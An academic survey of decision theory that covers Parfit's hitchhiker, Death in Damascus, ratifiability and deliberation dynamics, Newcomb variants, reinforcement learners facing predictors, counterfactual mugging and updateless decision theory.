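MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks why someone who prefers less time in prison should keep a resolution that gets her more. McClennen answers that a resolute agent never acts against the preferences she has when she chooses. On this view, the hitchhiker would like an extra $1,000, considered by itself, but her preference in town depends on how she got there. Because she is carrying out a plan that saved her life, she prefers to pay.

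Preferences that change with the context often seem irrational, as when rewording the same options changes what people choose. McClennen accepts this, but suggests that such preferences are sometimes useful "and hence rational". Parfit would object to this inference from useful to rational. If McClennen's argument rests on the usefulness of resoluteness, it requires a principle much like the one that the fatal threat example was meant to refute.

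Resoluteness also doesn't guarantee that people will keep their agreements. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) shows that a resolute agent has reason to comply with a contract when planning to exploit the other side would prevent an agreement. If the other side would agree anyway, and exploiting them would be at least as good for the agent, resoluteness no longer gives the agent a reason to comply. For example, a driver might be able to recognize hitchhikers who would pay nothing but not those who would pay $900 of the promised $1,000. A resolute hitchhiker would then plan from the start to pay $900.

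### What keeps the disposition in place

Once the hitchhiker reaches town, her disposition to pay has no further benefit for her. In ordinary life, she might still pay to protect her reputation or because she will need another ride. The example excludes such reasons, so something else has to keep her from abandoning the disposition.

She might be unable to change. A habit, a compulsion or a hypnotist's suggestion could make her pay regardless of what she wants at the time. MacIntosh calls this the mechanism interpretation of Gauthier's dispositions. It explains why a driver would trust her, but she would then be like someone who bound herself in advance, so her behavior in town wouldn't show that paying is a rational choice.

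She could also change her beliefs about rationality. Parfit imagines people who can keep a costly promise only if they believe that keeping it is rational. According to the theory of self-interest, they should then acquire this belief, perhaps by paying a hypnotist, who would also have to make them forget why they have it. If nobody can deceive anyone else, it might be rational for people to deceive themselves about what is rational, but this works only while they don't look into where the belief came from.

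MacIntosh prefers a third explanation, that she changes what she wants. He proposes that it is rational to have a set of preferences if no other set would serve those same preferences better. In the desert, the hitchhiker wants only to survive and keep her money. Her preferences would be better served if she also cared more about paying people who rescue her than about keeping $1,000, so she should come to care about this. In town, she judges any further change by her new preferences, and going back to her old ones would serve these worse. She now most wants to pay, so CDT recommends paying.

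This makes the disposition last without making it irrevocable. But it also changes the problem, because paying is no longer a sacrifice for her, so we can learn little from MacIntosh's hitchhiker about whether someone who still cares only about survival and money should pay. People also probably can't acquire a preference just because it would be useful, especially in the few minutes a driver might wait.

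If an agent can revise its own dispositions, the driver's prediction should depend on whether it would do so after the rescue. If the hitchhiker reviews her dispositions whenever her situation changes, and keeps only those that will be useful from then on, she will drop the disposition to pay as soon as she reaches town. A driver who understands this will predict that she won't pay, however sincerely she promises in the desert. If she instead asks which whole plan was best when she adopted it, she will keep the disposition, even though she could drop it at any time.

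Even a small chance that she will change her mind can be expensive. Suppose the driver can tell exactly how likely she is to pay and gives her a ride with the same probability. If she is certain to pay, she loses $1,000. If there is a 1% chance that she will not pay, her expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0.99 × $1,000, or about $10,980. But if the driver rescues anyone who is more likely than not to pay, someone with a 51% chance of paying is sure to get a ride and expects to pay only $510. How firm a disposition is worth having therefore depends on how precisely the predictor can measure it.

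## Choices that become worse once you expect to make them

Once the hitchhiker is safe, paying the driver no longer looks worthwhile to her. In some other problems, a choice loses its appeal even earlier, as soon as the agent expects to make it. The best-known example is in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which adapts an old story that Somerset Maugham used in a play. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says it will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that it was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

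In the decision problem, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book. Death filled in the book weeks ago, using reliable predictions of where the man would be, and the man dies only if the book lists the city he is in. Suppose he values survival at 100 and the trip to Aleppo at -1, and the prediction is right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
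|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Go to Aleppo | 99 | −1 |

Whichever city he expects to choose, the other has a much higher expected value under CDT. Let p be his credence that Death is in Aleppo. Staying is then worth 100p and going is worth 99 − 100p. If he expects to stay, p is 0.1, so staying is worth 10 and going 89. If he expects to go, p is 0.9, so staying is worth 90 and going 9.

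The two values are equal when p is 0.495. His credence about Death depends on q, the probability that he will go to Aleppo:

p = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

For p to be 0.495, q has to be about 0.494. Both cities are then worth 49.5 under CDT, so he is indifferent between them.

EDT gives a simpler answer, which is that he should stay. Given that he stays, he has a 10% chance of survival, which is worth 10. Given that he goes, he has the same chance, but the trip costs 1, which leaves 9. FDT gives the same answer if Death made the prediction by modeling the man's decision procedure.

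### Ratifiable choices

A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is confident of making it. Under CDT, two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable and one-boxing is not, because taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whichever choice the agent expects to make. In the Damascus case, neither choice of city is ratifiable.

Richard Jeffrey revised EDT in 1983 by adding a ratifiability test. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the revised theory recommends smoking in the lesion case and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They argue that FDT doesn't need the test, since its followers already suppose that the forecast changes with the choice.

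The man could also use a mixed strategy, leaving the choice to a random device with fixed probabilities. Going to Aleppo with probability 0.494 is only weakly ratifiable, because someone who expects to follow this strategy sees every alternative as equally good. Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, quotes Gibbard's complaint that it would be strange to require one particular mixture of two acts that offer equal prospects.

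Requiring choices to be ratifiable can also lead to a bad choice. In a case by Anil Gupta, Samantha can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Because of how certain lesions are distributed, cigar smokers would usually be better off with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers with cigars. Both groups would be worst off not smoking, but nonsmokers are usually best off as they are. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable act. But if Samantha is wavering between cigars and cigarettes, she has good evidence that not smoking would be the worst choice for her. This case persuaded Andy Egan to give up ratifiability as a requirement. Harper replies that a suitable mixture of cigars and cigarettes is also ratifiable, and clearly better for her than not smoking.

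### Deliberation as a process

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, observes that deliberation can change course even when the only new information comes from the deliberation itself. Brian Skyrms modeled this as a process in which the agent approaches a decision gradually:

1. Start with a probability of choosing each act.
2. Work out what these probabilities imply about the predictor's forecast.
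3. Calculate the value of each act under CDT.
4. Raise the probability of the act that looks better, without becoming certain of it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the probabilities stop changing.

Suppose the man in Damascus starts out equally likely to stay or go. His credence that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.5, so staying is worth 50 and going is worth 49. He therefore leans toward staying and lowers his probability of going to 0.49. Now his credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.492, so staying is worth 49.2 and going is worth 49.8, and he leans back toward going. If his adjustments are small enough, his probability of going settles at 0.494.

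Harper discusses a similar case by James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT. You are deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands tremble. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Killing the despot is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. At first, the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so CDT seems to recommend it.

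But finding that you are inclined to shoot is evidence that you have the lesion. Joyce compares acting on the first calculation to taking another card in blackjack without looking at the one already dealt face down. He thinks you should act on your calculation only once it includes all the relevant evidence that is freely available. By then, your credence that you have the lesion is 25%, the probability that you will shoot is about 32%, and shooting and not shooting are both worth 0.

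Whether the process gets there depends on how the agent adjusts. In an appendix to Harper's chapter, Sona Ghosh simulated Joyce's case with several rules. One multiplied the probability of each act by the ratio of its value to the average value. This rule can't handle negative values, so Ghosh first added 30 to every payoff. It reached the expected point after 164 rounds. A second rule, based on John Nash's work in game theory, overcorrected and kept switching between a 7% and an 86% probability of shooting. Ghosh made it settle by taking half of the rule's first step, a quarter of its second, and so on. But when steps shrink this fast, the probability has to settle somewhere, even if the agent isn't indifferent there.

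Skyrms proved a more general result for problems with two acts and two states in which neither act is ratifiable. An agent who always shifts continuously toward the act that currently looks better ends at the ratifiable mixture. This happens because an agent who is nearly certain of choosing either act has a reason to move away from it, and continuous adjustment can't jump past the point of indifference.

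These models also bear on the tickle defense of EDT. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger describes processes of deliberation in which the defense works for Newcomb's problem, so that EDT comes to agree with CDT.

### What to do when indifferent

The man in Damascus still has to choose where to be tomorrow. Joyce thinks that once he has considered all the evidence, he can rationally pick either city. He will regret his choice as soon as he makes it, but Joyce argues that this is no reason against it, because the regret will rest on a belief about Death's location that he doesn't fully trust before he chooses.

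Frank Arntzenius accepts the maxim that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision, and suggests that a mixed decision consists of having certain credences about what one will do. On this view, decision theory is a way to evaluate those credences, not a way for the man to choose a city. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that this approach often depends on miscalculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's.

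Harper has long favored following the ratifiable mixture, and he reports a calculation that seems to support this, but its equations don't determine a single answer. Joyce writes the value of each act as an average of its values given each possible decision, weighted by the probability of that decision. When Ghosh solved Joyce's equations for the despot case, the probability of choosing the mixture came out as 1, but according to a footnote, changing one number in its thirteenth decimal place can turn this into 0. The equation for the mixture is a weighted average of the other two, so the equations are also satisfied by a 32% probability of deciding to shoot, a 68% probability of deciding not to, and no chance of choosing the mixture.

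Ahmed has a stronger objection to Joyce's view. Suppose the man can buy a fair coin whose outcome Death can't foresee. Letting the coin choose the city gives him a 50% chance of survival, which is worth 49.5 after subtracting half the cost of a trip. Under EDT, staying is worth 10, so he should pay up to 39.5 for the coin. Under CDT, he should pay nothing, because when he is indifferent between the cities he already values each at 49.5. Ahmed calls this "absurd advice", since only 10% of the people who pick a city for themselves survive.

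Joyce accepts the conclusion. The man knows that whichever city he chooses will probably be the wrong one, but he doesn't know which one that is until he chooses. Until then, his evidence gives him about an even chance in either city, so Joyce thinks buying the coin would be paying for something he already has. Joyce agrees that the man should pay for a coin offered in advance, to avoid facing the choice. With the numbers used here, he should pay up to about 40 in advance for a coin that will be worth nothing to him when it is time to choose. Harper finds Joyce's arguments nearly convincing, but says he would still be unwilling to pick either city if the predictor were perfect.

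Whether EDT or CDT does better depends on what Death can predict. Schwarz's post *Dicing with death* considers four possibilities, depending on whether Death can foresee the coin toss and whether it can foresee how the man's indecision will end. EDT does better than CDT only if Death can foresee how the indecision will end but not the coin toss. If Death can't foresee how it will end, an undecided man has a 50% chance of survival without paying for anything, so CDT does better.

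Schwarz also doubts that CDT recommends indecision in the difficult case. In Skyrms's models, the agent compares each option with the value of remaining undecided. If Death can foresee how the man's indecision will end, remaining undecided is worth only about 9.5 to him, while each city seems to be worth 49.5. He therefore has a reason to decide, but no city is a stable choice.

Some predictors punish randomizing. If the penalty comes after the agent tosses a coin, it is an ordinary consequence of tossing, and CDT recommends not tossing. But Death might instead forecast whether the man will toss a coin and, if so, wait in both cities. A man who expects to toss the coin then expects to die wherever he goes, so he would rather stay and avoid a possible trip. But whichever city he expects to choose, the other looks safer, so none of his three options (tossing, staying or going to Aleppo) is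 ratifiable. On Joyce's view, he could still be indifferent between the cities and pick one without a coin, unless Death also treats indecision as randomizing. EDT recommends staying and accepting a 10% chance of survival.

An agent can also end up indifferent between two acts that both lose money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes, A and B, for $1 each. The buyer can take one or neither, and the seller has put $3 in each box that he predicted the buyer wouldn't take. At least one box must contain money, so the buyer's credences that A and B contain money add up to at least 1. At least one of those credences is therefore 0.5 or higher, and CDT values that box at $1.50 or more, so it always recommends buying. But if the seller is right 75% of the time about people who buy, they get $3 only a quarter of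 the time and lose an average of 25 cents. Deliberating longer doesn't help, because it leaves the buyer indifferent between A and B, with both looking better than declining.

### The psychopath button

In 2007, Egan used a similar instability to argue against CDT. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he cares more about staying alive, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Most people think he shouldn't press it. Egan argues that under CDT, Paul should press it, because he currently thinks he is probably not a psychopath and pressing the button wouldn't make him one.

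Suppose pressing is worth 10 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Of the people who press, 90% are psychopaths, compared with 5% of those who don't. If Paul expects not to press, pressing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. If he expects to press, pressing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 90 = −80.

Schwarz replies that a reflective follower of CDT couldn't decide to press, because by then not pressing would look much better. But they couldn't decide against pressing either, because that would restore their confidence that they aren't a psychopath. With these numbers, Paul is indifferent when his credence that he is a psychopath is 10%, which corresponds to about a 6% probability that he will press.

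Joyce's view answers Egan's claim that CDT requires Paul to press, but it still allows him to press. That is hard to accept when 90% of the people who press the button die. Joyce gives little weight to such intuitions, because psychologists have found many systematic errors in how people judge choices, and these errors often persist after reflection. Harper adds that people may be reacting to the killing rather than the instability. The despot case reduces this problem, since killing a tyrant is easier to justify.

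In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow explains how such intuitions could mislead us. Two boxes contain $100 each if a reliable predictor expected you to take the left one and $10 each if it expected you to take the right one. As you lean left, you become more confident that the boxes hold $100, so it can feel as though you are putting the money there. But you control only your belief about the boxes, and a friend who could see inside would see no reason to prefer either one. This explanation fits Gallow's boxes better than the button. A friend who knew whether Paul was a psychopath would urge him to press if he wasn't one and not to press if he was. Paul doesn't know whether he is one, but his inclination to press is evidence about it.

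Risk aversion could also be part of the explanation. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that causal decision theorists can treat some unstable cases as they already treat risk aversion, either by allowing for it in their theory or by explaining it away. Paul risks death only if he presses the button. If he would refuse even a 5% risk of death in exchange for a better world, not pressing is ratifiable and the instability disappears.

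Other philosophers connect the button to Newcomb's problem. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* argues that the button case is no counterexample to CDT, given what causal decision theorists already accept about Newcomb's problem. Noonan instead argues that if two-boxing is rational, so is pressing the button, and that since pressing isn't rational, two-boxing isn't either. A causal decision theorist can reply that two-boxing still looks best to someone who expects to do it, while pressing the button doesn't.

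### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" problem adds a second choice to a version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent chooses one box or both, then must bet on whether the prediction was right before seeing what is in the opaque box. A bet that it was right wins $25 if correct and loses $75 if not. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 if correct and loses $25 if not.

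| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is more than 75% accurate, the agent should bet "right" at the second stage under either theory. At 90% accuracy, this bet gains $15 on average. Ahmed uses the case to attack the dominance argument for two-boxing:

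1. The dominance argument relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off.
2. Whatever supports this principle also supports the same principle for sequences of acts.
3. A follower of CDT will bet "right", and so will end up with the first or third plan in the table.
4. The first plan always pays $50 less than the fourth, and the third always pays $50 less than the second.
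5. So CDT violates the principle for sequences, and causal decision theorists can't rely on the principle for single acts.

Ahmed accepts that EDT violates the principle for sequences too. He only wants to show that "you could have done better" is no reason to prefer CDT.

Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* rejects step 2. When you choose how many boxes to take, you can't control how you will bet later, so you should treat the later choice like another person's. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have made that happen alone. Similarly, someone who takes one box and bets "right" would have done better by reversing both choices, but they controlled only one choice at each stage.

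Schwarz accepts that the agent's choices then depend on whether they are made together or one at a time. Suppose the predictor is almost perfect but can't foresee how a state of indecision will end. If the agent could choose a whole plan at once, the only stable state would be indecision between the second and fourth plans, with an expected payoff of $75. If the agent chooses one step at a time and knows how they will bet, taking one box is ratifiable and pays about $125. Taking both boxes is also ratifiable but pays only about $25, so Schwarz's preferred form of CDT, which chooses the best stable option, takes one box. The agent therefore does better without control over both choices at once, which is odd for a theory that bases its advice on what the agent can control.

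Neal argues that the problem can't arise with an ordinary statistical predictor. He imagines a display that shows "1" or "2" for the number of boxes, and a button that switches between them. A bell rings when about ten minutes remain, but the participant doesn't know exactly when time will run out. If she uses CDT to choose between whole plans, she will keep changing her mind and pressing the button. The display will show "1" about half the time if the transparent box is empty, and about a sixth of the time if it contains $40 and the predictor is 80% accurate.

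Her final choice therefore depends on exactly when she presses the button, which may depend on thoughts about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation could predict her choice with the required accuracy. He also thinks forbidding randomization in such problems makes no sense, because reasoning by CDT effectively randomizes the choice. He suggests that the case of the two $1 boxes may be impossible for the same reason.

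If the predictor does simulate her, she has to allow that she may be the simulation. Neal calculates that taking one box and betting "right" is then the only ratifiable plan when the transparent box is empty. That plan is worth nearly $125, more than any other plan could be, so CDT and EDT agree.

Neal's argument that Ahmed's problem is impossible applies only if enough participants keep changing their minds. Ahmed and Schwarz both discuss agents who first work out how they will bet, and Neal grants that these agents seem to reach a stable decision. Their decision may depend on what they first believed about the prediction, and a statistical predictor might be able to forecast that. So Neal doesn't show that the problem is impossible for the agents Ahmed has in mind.

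### Programs that learn from rewards

Computer programs can face similar problems even if they weren't programmed with any decision theory. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts and adjusts its behavior to get more reward. A value-based learner estimates the reward that follows each act and usually takes the act with the highest estimate. Standard methods assume that the environment responds only to what the program does, not to its policy.

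*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by James Bell and colleagues (2021), studied environments that respond to the agent's policy. It showed that value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies and may never reach the best one, according to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026).

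Suppose a program playing Newcomb's problem one-boxes 95% of the time, and a predictor that reads its policy fills the opaque box with the same probability. One-boxing then earns an average of $950,000 and two-boxing $951,000, so the program learns to take both boxes. As it does, the predictor fills the box less often and both averages fall, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead. If the predictor instead foresaw each individual act, the program would find the million mostly after one-boxing and would learn to one-box. In an environment like Death in Damascus, only a mixture is ratifiable, so a program that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated payoff may keep switching between cities.

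Aryal and colleagues built a different kind of agent based on a theory called infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and maximizes its expected reward. An infra-Bayesian agent can also leave some hypotheses without probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the worst of them.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and a predictor with accuracy R forecasts one-boxing with probability

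p(2R − 1) + (1 − R)

The expected reward in dollars is ten times the probability that the opaque box is full, plus 1 − p from the transparent box, where p is the probability that the agent one-boxes. This reward rises with p when the predictor's accuracy, R, is above 0.55, so always one-boxing is then the best policy. At R = 0.9, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each level of accuracy.

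But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that used this information to compare the expected rewards of whole policies would also have one-boxed. The test shows that it matters whether a program evaluates policies or acts, but not that worst-case reasoning helps with predictors.

Their main test of learning had no predictor. The agent repeatedly chose between two arms. One paid $1 with probability 0.7, and the other paid $1 with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a chance of losing $1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always took the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is how much less an agent earned, in expectation, than the best policy for someone who knew which world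 they were in.

| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent that was badly wrong about the danger, but no better than one that was right about it. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made its median regret about 100 times the Bayesian agent's.

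## Why one act can look rational before the facts are seen and irrational after

Whether we evaluate acts or policies matters most when the agent learns something about the prediction before choosing. The simplest example is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there. In a similar version by Gibbard and Harper, as Neal describes it, the agent opens the opaque box, keeps whatever it holds, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 in the other box too.

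### Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate, both for people who take one box whatever they see and for people who take both whatever they see.

| What we hold fixed | One box | Both boxes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The million is there | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both, by $1,000 |
| The million isn't there | $0 | $1,000 | Both, by $1,000 |
| Only the predictor's accuracy, while the agent's policy varies | $990,000 | $11,000 | One, by $979,000 |

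Each comparison is correct, given what it holds fixed. Of 1,000 people who always take one box, 990 see the million and leave with it, and 10 leave with nothing. Of 1,000 people who always take both, 10 leave with $1,001,000 and 990 leave with $1,000. Every one-boxer could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes, yet one-boxers as a group end up with far more than two-boxers. The dispute is about which comparison should guide someone who already sees a full box.

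| Theory | Before looking | After seeing the million |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes |
| FDT | One box | One box |

Only EDT changes its advice once the agent can see the money. Choosing one box is evidence that the million is there, but an agent who can see it no longer needs that evidence. FDT still recommends one box, because if the agent's procedure were to take both boxes on seeing the million, the box would probably have been empty. FDT recommends that Parfit's hitchhiker pay once she is safe for the same reason.

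Neal considers the transparent version not entirely coherent, because the boxes reveal the forecast and a contrary agent can defy it. One way to avoid this is to have the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing the million, and fill the box if it expects the agent to take one box. The best policy is then to take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't, which has an expected payoff of $990,010. So even someone who judges policies in advance has no reason to leave the $1,000 when the other box is empty.

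### Paying not to look

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. A follower of CDT doesn't care whether she looks, because she will take both boxes anyway. A follower of EDT avoids looking, because she knows she will take only the opaque box if she doesn't look and both boxes if she does. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she expects $990,000 if she doesn't look and $11,000 if she does, so she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking.

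It might seem that she could avoid this by evaluating her whole policy. Everitt and colleagues show that EDT has two natural versions for an agent that makes a series of choices. They differ in what the agent uses to predict its next observation:

- action-evidential: P(next observation | history, next act)
- policy-evidential: P(next observation | history, next act, policy for all later acts)

The history is everything the agent has done and observed so far. CDT has only one version, because it supposes that an intervention sets the agent's later acts, and this supposition gives no evidence about anything that happens before those acts.

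Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people ill and fond of cats. Suppose half of all people have it, and 80% of those with the parasite would pet a kitten if they met one, compared with 20% of those without. The illness lowers utility by 10, seeing a doctor who can remove the parasite lowers it by 4, and petting a kitten raises it by 1. Under both versions of EDT, the agent plans not to pet any kitten she meets, because petting it would be evidence that she has the parasite.

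Now suppose kittens are rare and she hasn't met one. Under the action-evidential version, she still thinks she has a 50% chance of being infected, so she expects to lose about 5 and goes to the doctor. Under the policy-evidential version, she already counts her plan as evidence. Only 20% of people who wouldn't pet a kitten are infected, so she expects to lose 2 and stays home.

Neither version recommends one-boxing after she has looked into the box, because both formulas include her history, which now includes what she saw. A theory that recommends one-boxing at that point must evaluate policies using the probabilities she had before looking.

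### Paying to learn the common cause

An agent might also be able to buy information about the prediction. John Pollock's *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010) argues for a form of CDT by considering how the predictor makes its forecasts. In an example that Neal discusses, the predictor relies on a gene. It fills the box for people with the "one-box" variant and leaves it empty for people with the "two-box" variant. For $500, you can find out which variant you have. The argument is roughly this:

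1. If you learn that you have the one-box variant, you know the million is there, so you should take both boxes.
2. If you learn that you have the two-box variant, you know the box is empty, so you should take both boxes.
3. If you should choose the same act whatever you learn, you should choose it without learning anything.
4. So you should take both boxes now and keep your $500.

The third premise is a form of the "sure-thing" principle. Ahmed rejects it here because he thinks different acts can be rational before and after you learn the common cause. He adds that it would beg the question against EDT to assume that a change in what your act is evidence for matters only if you also learn something about causes.

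Neal sides with Pollock. He returns to the lesion that makes people follow CDT and therefore smoke. He asks whether you should pay a small sum to find out if you have it. He thinks EDT would recommend paying and then smoking regardless of the result, which he calls "clearly irrational".

Whether EDT recommends paying depends on what paying is evidence for. In Neal's lesion case, followers of CDT don't pay, so paying is a sign that you don't have the lesion. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, declining the test and taking one box is worth $900,000 under EDT. The table shows the value of taking the test and then taking both boxes.

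| Chance that the million is there, given that you take the test | Value, after paying $500 |
|---|---|
| 10%, because the predictor foresaw that you would end up taking both boxes | $100,500 |
| 50%, because taking the test is no evidence about the forecast | $500,500 |
| 90%, because taking the test is as good a sign as one-boxing | $900,500 |

EDT recommends paying only in the last case. In the other two, it recommends declining the test even if it were free. Neal stipulates that hardly anyone gets the chance to take the test, and that the chance comes only after the prediction. The last case is then the most natural, since the people who want the test are mostly those who would otherwise take one box. They pay $500 and end up taking $1,000 that they could have taken without the test. A follower of CDT would see this as a waste of money, but a follower of EDT can answer that people who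 do this average $500 more than people who decline the test and take one box.

Pollock also claims that if the two variants are equally common, rational and informed people will receive $501,000 on average by taking both boxes. Neal objects that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. If rational two-boxers can expect that much, taking both boxes is not a sign that the opaque box is probably empty.

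### What people do before they know

Many people choose differently before they know the facts than after. In experiments published in 1992, Shafir and Tversky had participants play prisoner's dilemmas for small sums, and sometimes told them what the other player had chosen. Participants cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. Some must therefore have cooperated when they didn't know, even though they would have defected whatever they learned.

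Shafir and Tversky then gave 40 of their participants the Newcomb problem with the fictitious MIT program. Box A held 20 points and Box B held 250 or nothing. They told participants that 92% of people who took only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of people who took both. On these figures, the expected score under EDT is 230 points for taking only Box B (0.92 × 250) and 62.5 for taking both (0.17 × 250 + 20). Sixty-five percent of the participants took only Box B.

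Shafir and Tversky call it "quasi-magical" thinking when people act as if they could influence something that is already settled, even if they wouldn't say that they can. Neal thinks this explains much of the appeal of one-boxing, because a real prediction would have many obscure causes.

But the prisoner's dilemma results also fit EDT. If you think other participants reason much as you do, your cooperation is evidence that the other player cooperates, until you learn what that player did. The experiments show that many people violate the sure-thing principle, but they don't show that this is a mistake. The Newcomb result is weak evidence about how careful reasoners would choose. Neal points out that only about a dollar was at stake and participants answered dozens of other questions in the same 40-minute session.

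### Counterfactual mugging

FDT recommends one-boxing even when you can see the million, but the one-boxer at least leaves with the million. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), you get nothing in return for paying. Omega, an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You learn all this only when Omega tells you that the coin landed tails, and you will never meet Omega again.

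Before you see the facts, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once you see that you are the one asked to pay, paying costs you $100 and gains you nothing. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains how the standard theories' advice depends on when you could commit yourself, assuming that Omega predicts your choice by scanning and simulating you.

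| When you get the chance to commit | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega scans you | Commit to paying | Commit to paying |
| After the scan, before you learn how the coin landed | Refuse | Commit to paying |
| After you learn that it landed tails | Refuse | Refuse |

This assumes you are sure that you aren't the simulation. If you might be, then paying could cause the original to receive $10,000. For someone who cares about the original, CDT recommends paying if the chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 101.

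A commenter on Nesov's post compares the problem to a raffle with two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. Your neighbor buys one for you while you are out, and it loses. Most people would agree that you owe him $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But your neighbor is a friend whose goodwill you want to keep, and he spent $100 on your behalf, whereas Omega has lost nothing. According to LessWrong, framing has a similar effect. Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay if Omega regularly makes such offers. But refusing could then cost them money in later rounds.

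The main objection to paying is that the $4,950 is an average over two outcomes, and you know that one of them didn't happen. Paying because it does better on average assumes that the outcome you have ruled out should still count, which is the point in dispute. Someone who favors paying can answer that we are considering the problem before facing it, when the coin could still land either way. This is a good reason to want to be someone who pays, but it doesn't answer the objection for someone who first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

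A symmetrical version gives a stronger argument against ignoring what you would have done otherwise. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 either way, and people who always refuse gain nothing. But in this version the payer receives the $10,000, and EDT also recommends paying, since paying on tails is evidence that you would have paid on heads. You can therefore pay in the symmetrical version for your own benefit and still refuse in Nesov's.

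### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in August 2009. An agent that follows it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, the probabilities it had before making any observations, and then does whatever that policy says about its present situation. As in Meacham's cohesive decision theory, what the agent observes affects only which act the policy prescribes, not which policy is best. Using o for what the agent has observed and E for expected utility, we can compare UDT with EDT as follows:

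- EDT: choose the act a with the highest E(utility | a, o)
- UDT 1.0: choose the act a with the highest E(utility | a is my response to o)
- UDT 1.1: choose the policy with the highest E(utility | policy), then do what it prescribes for o

Dai introduced UDT 1.1 because an agent following UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. If the agent is 90% confident that it would have chosen $10 after the other result, choosing $10 has an expected value of $9 and choosing $20 only $2. An agent following UDT 1.0 could therefore settle for $10. An agent following UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it chooses $20 whichever way the coin lands.

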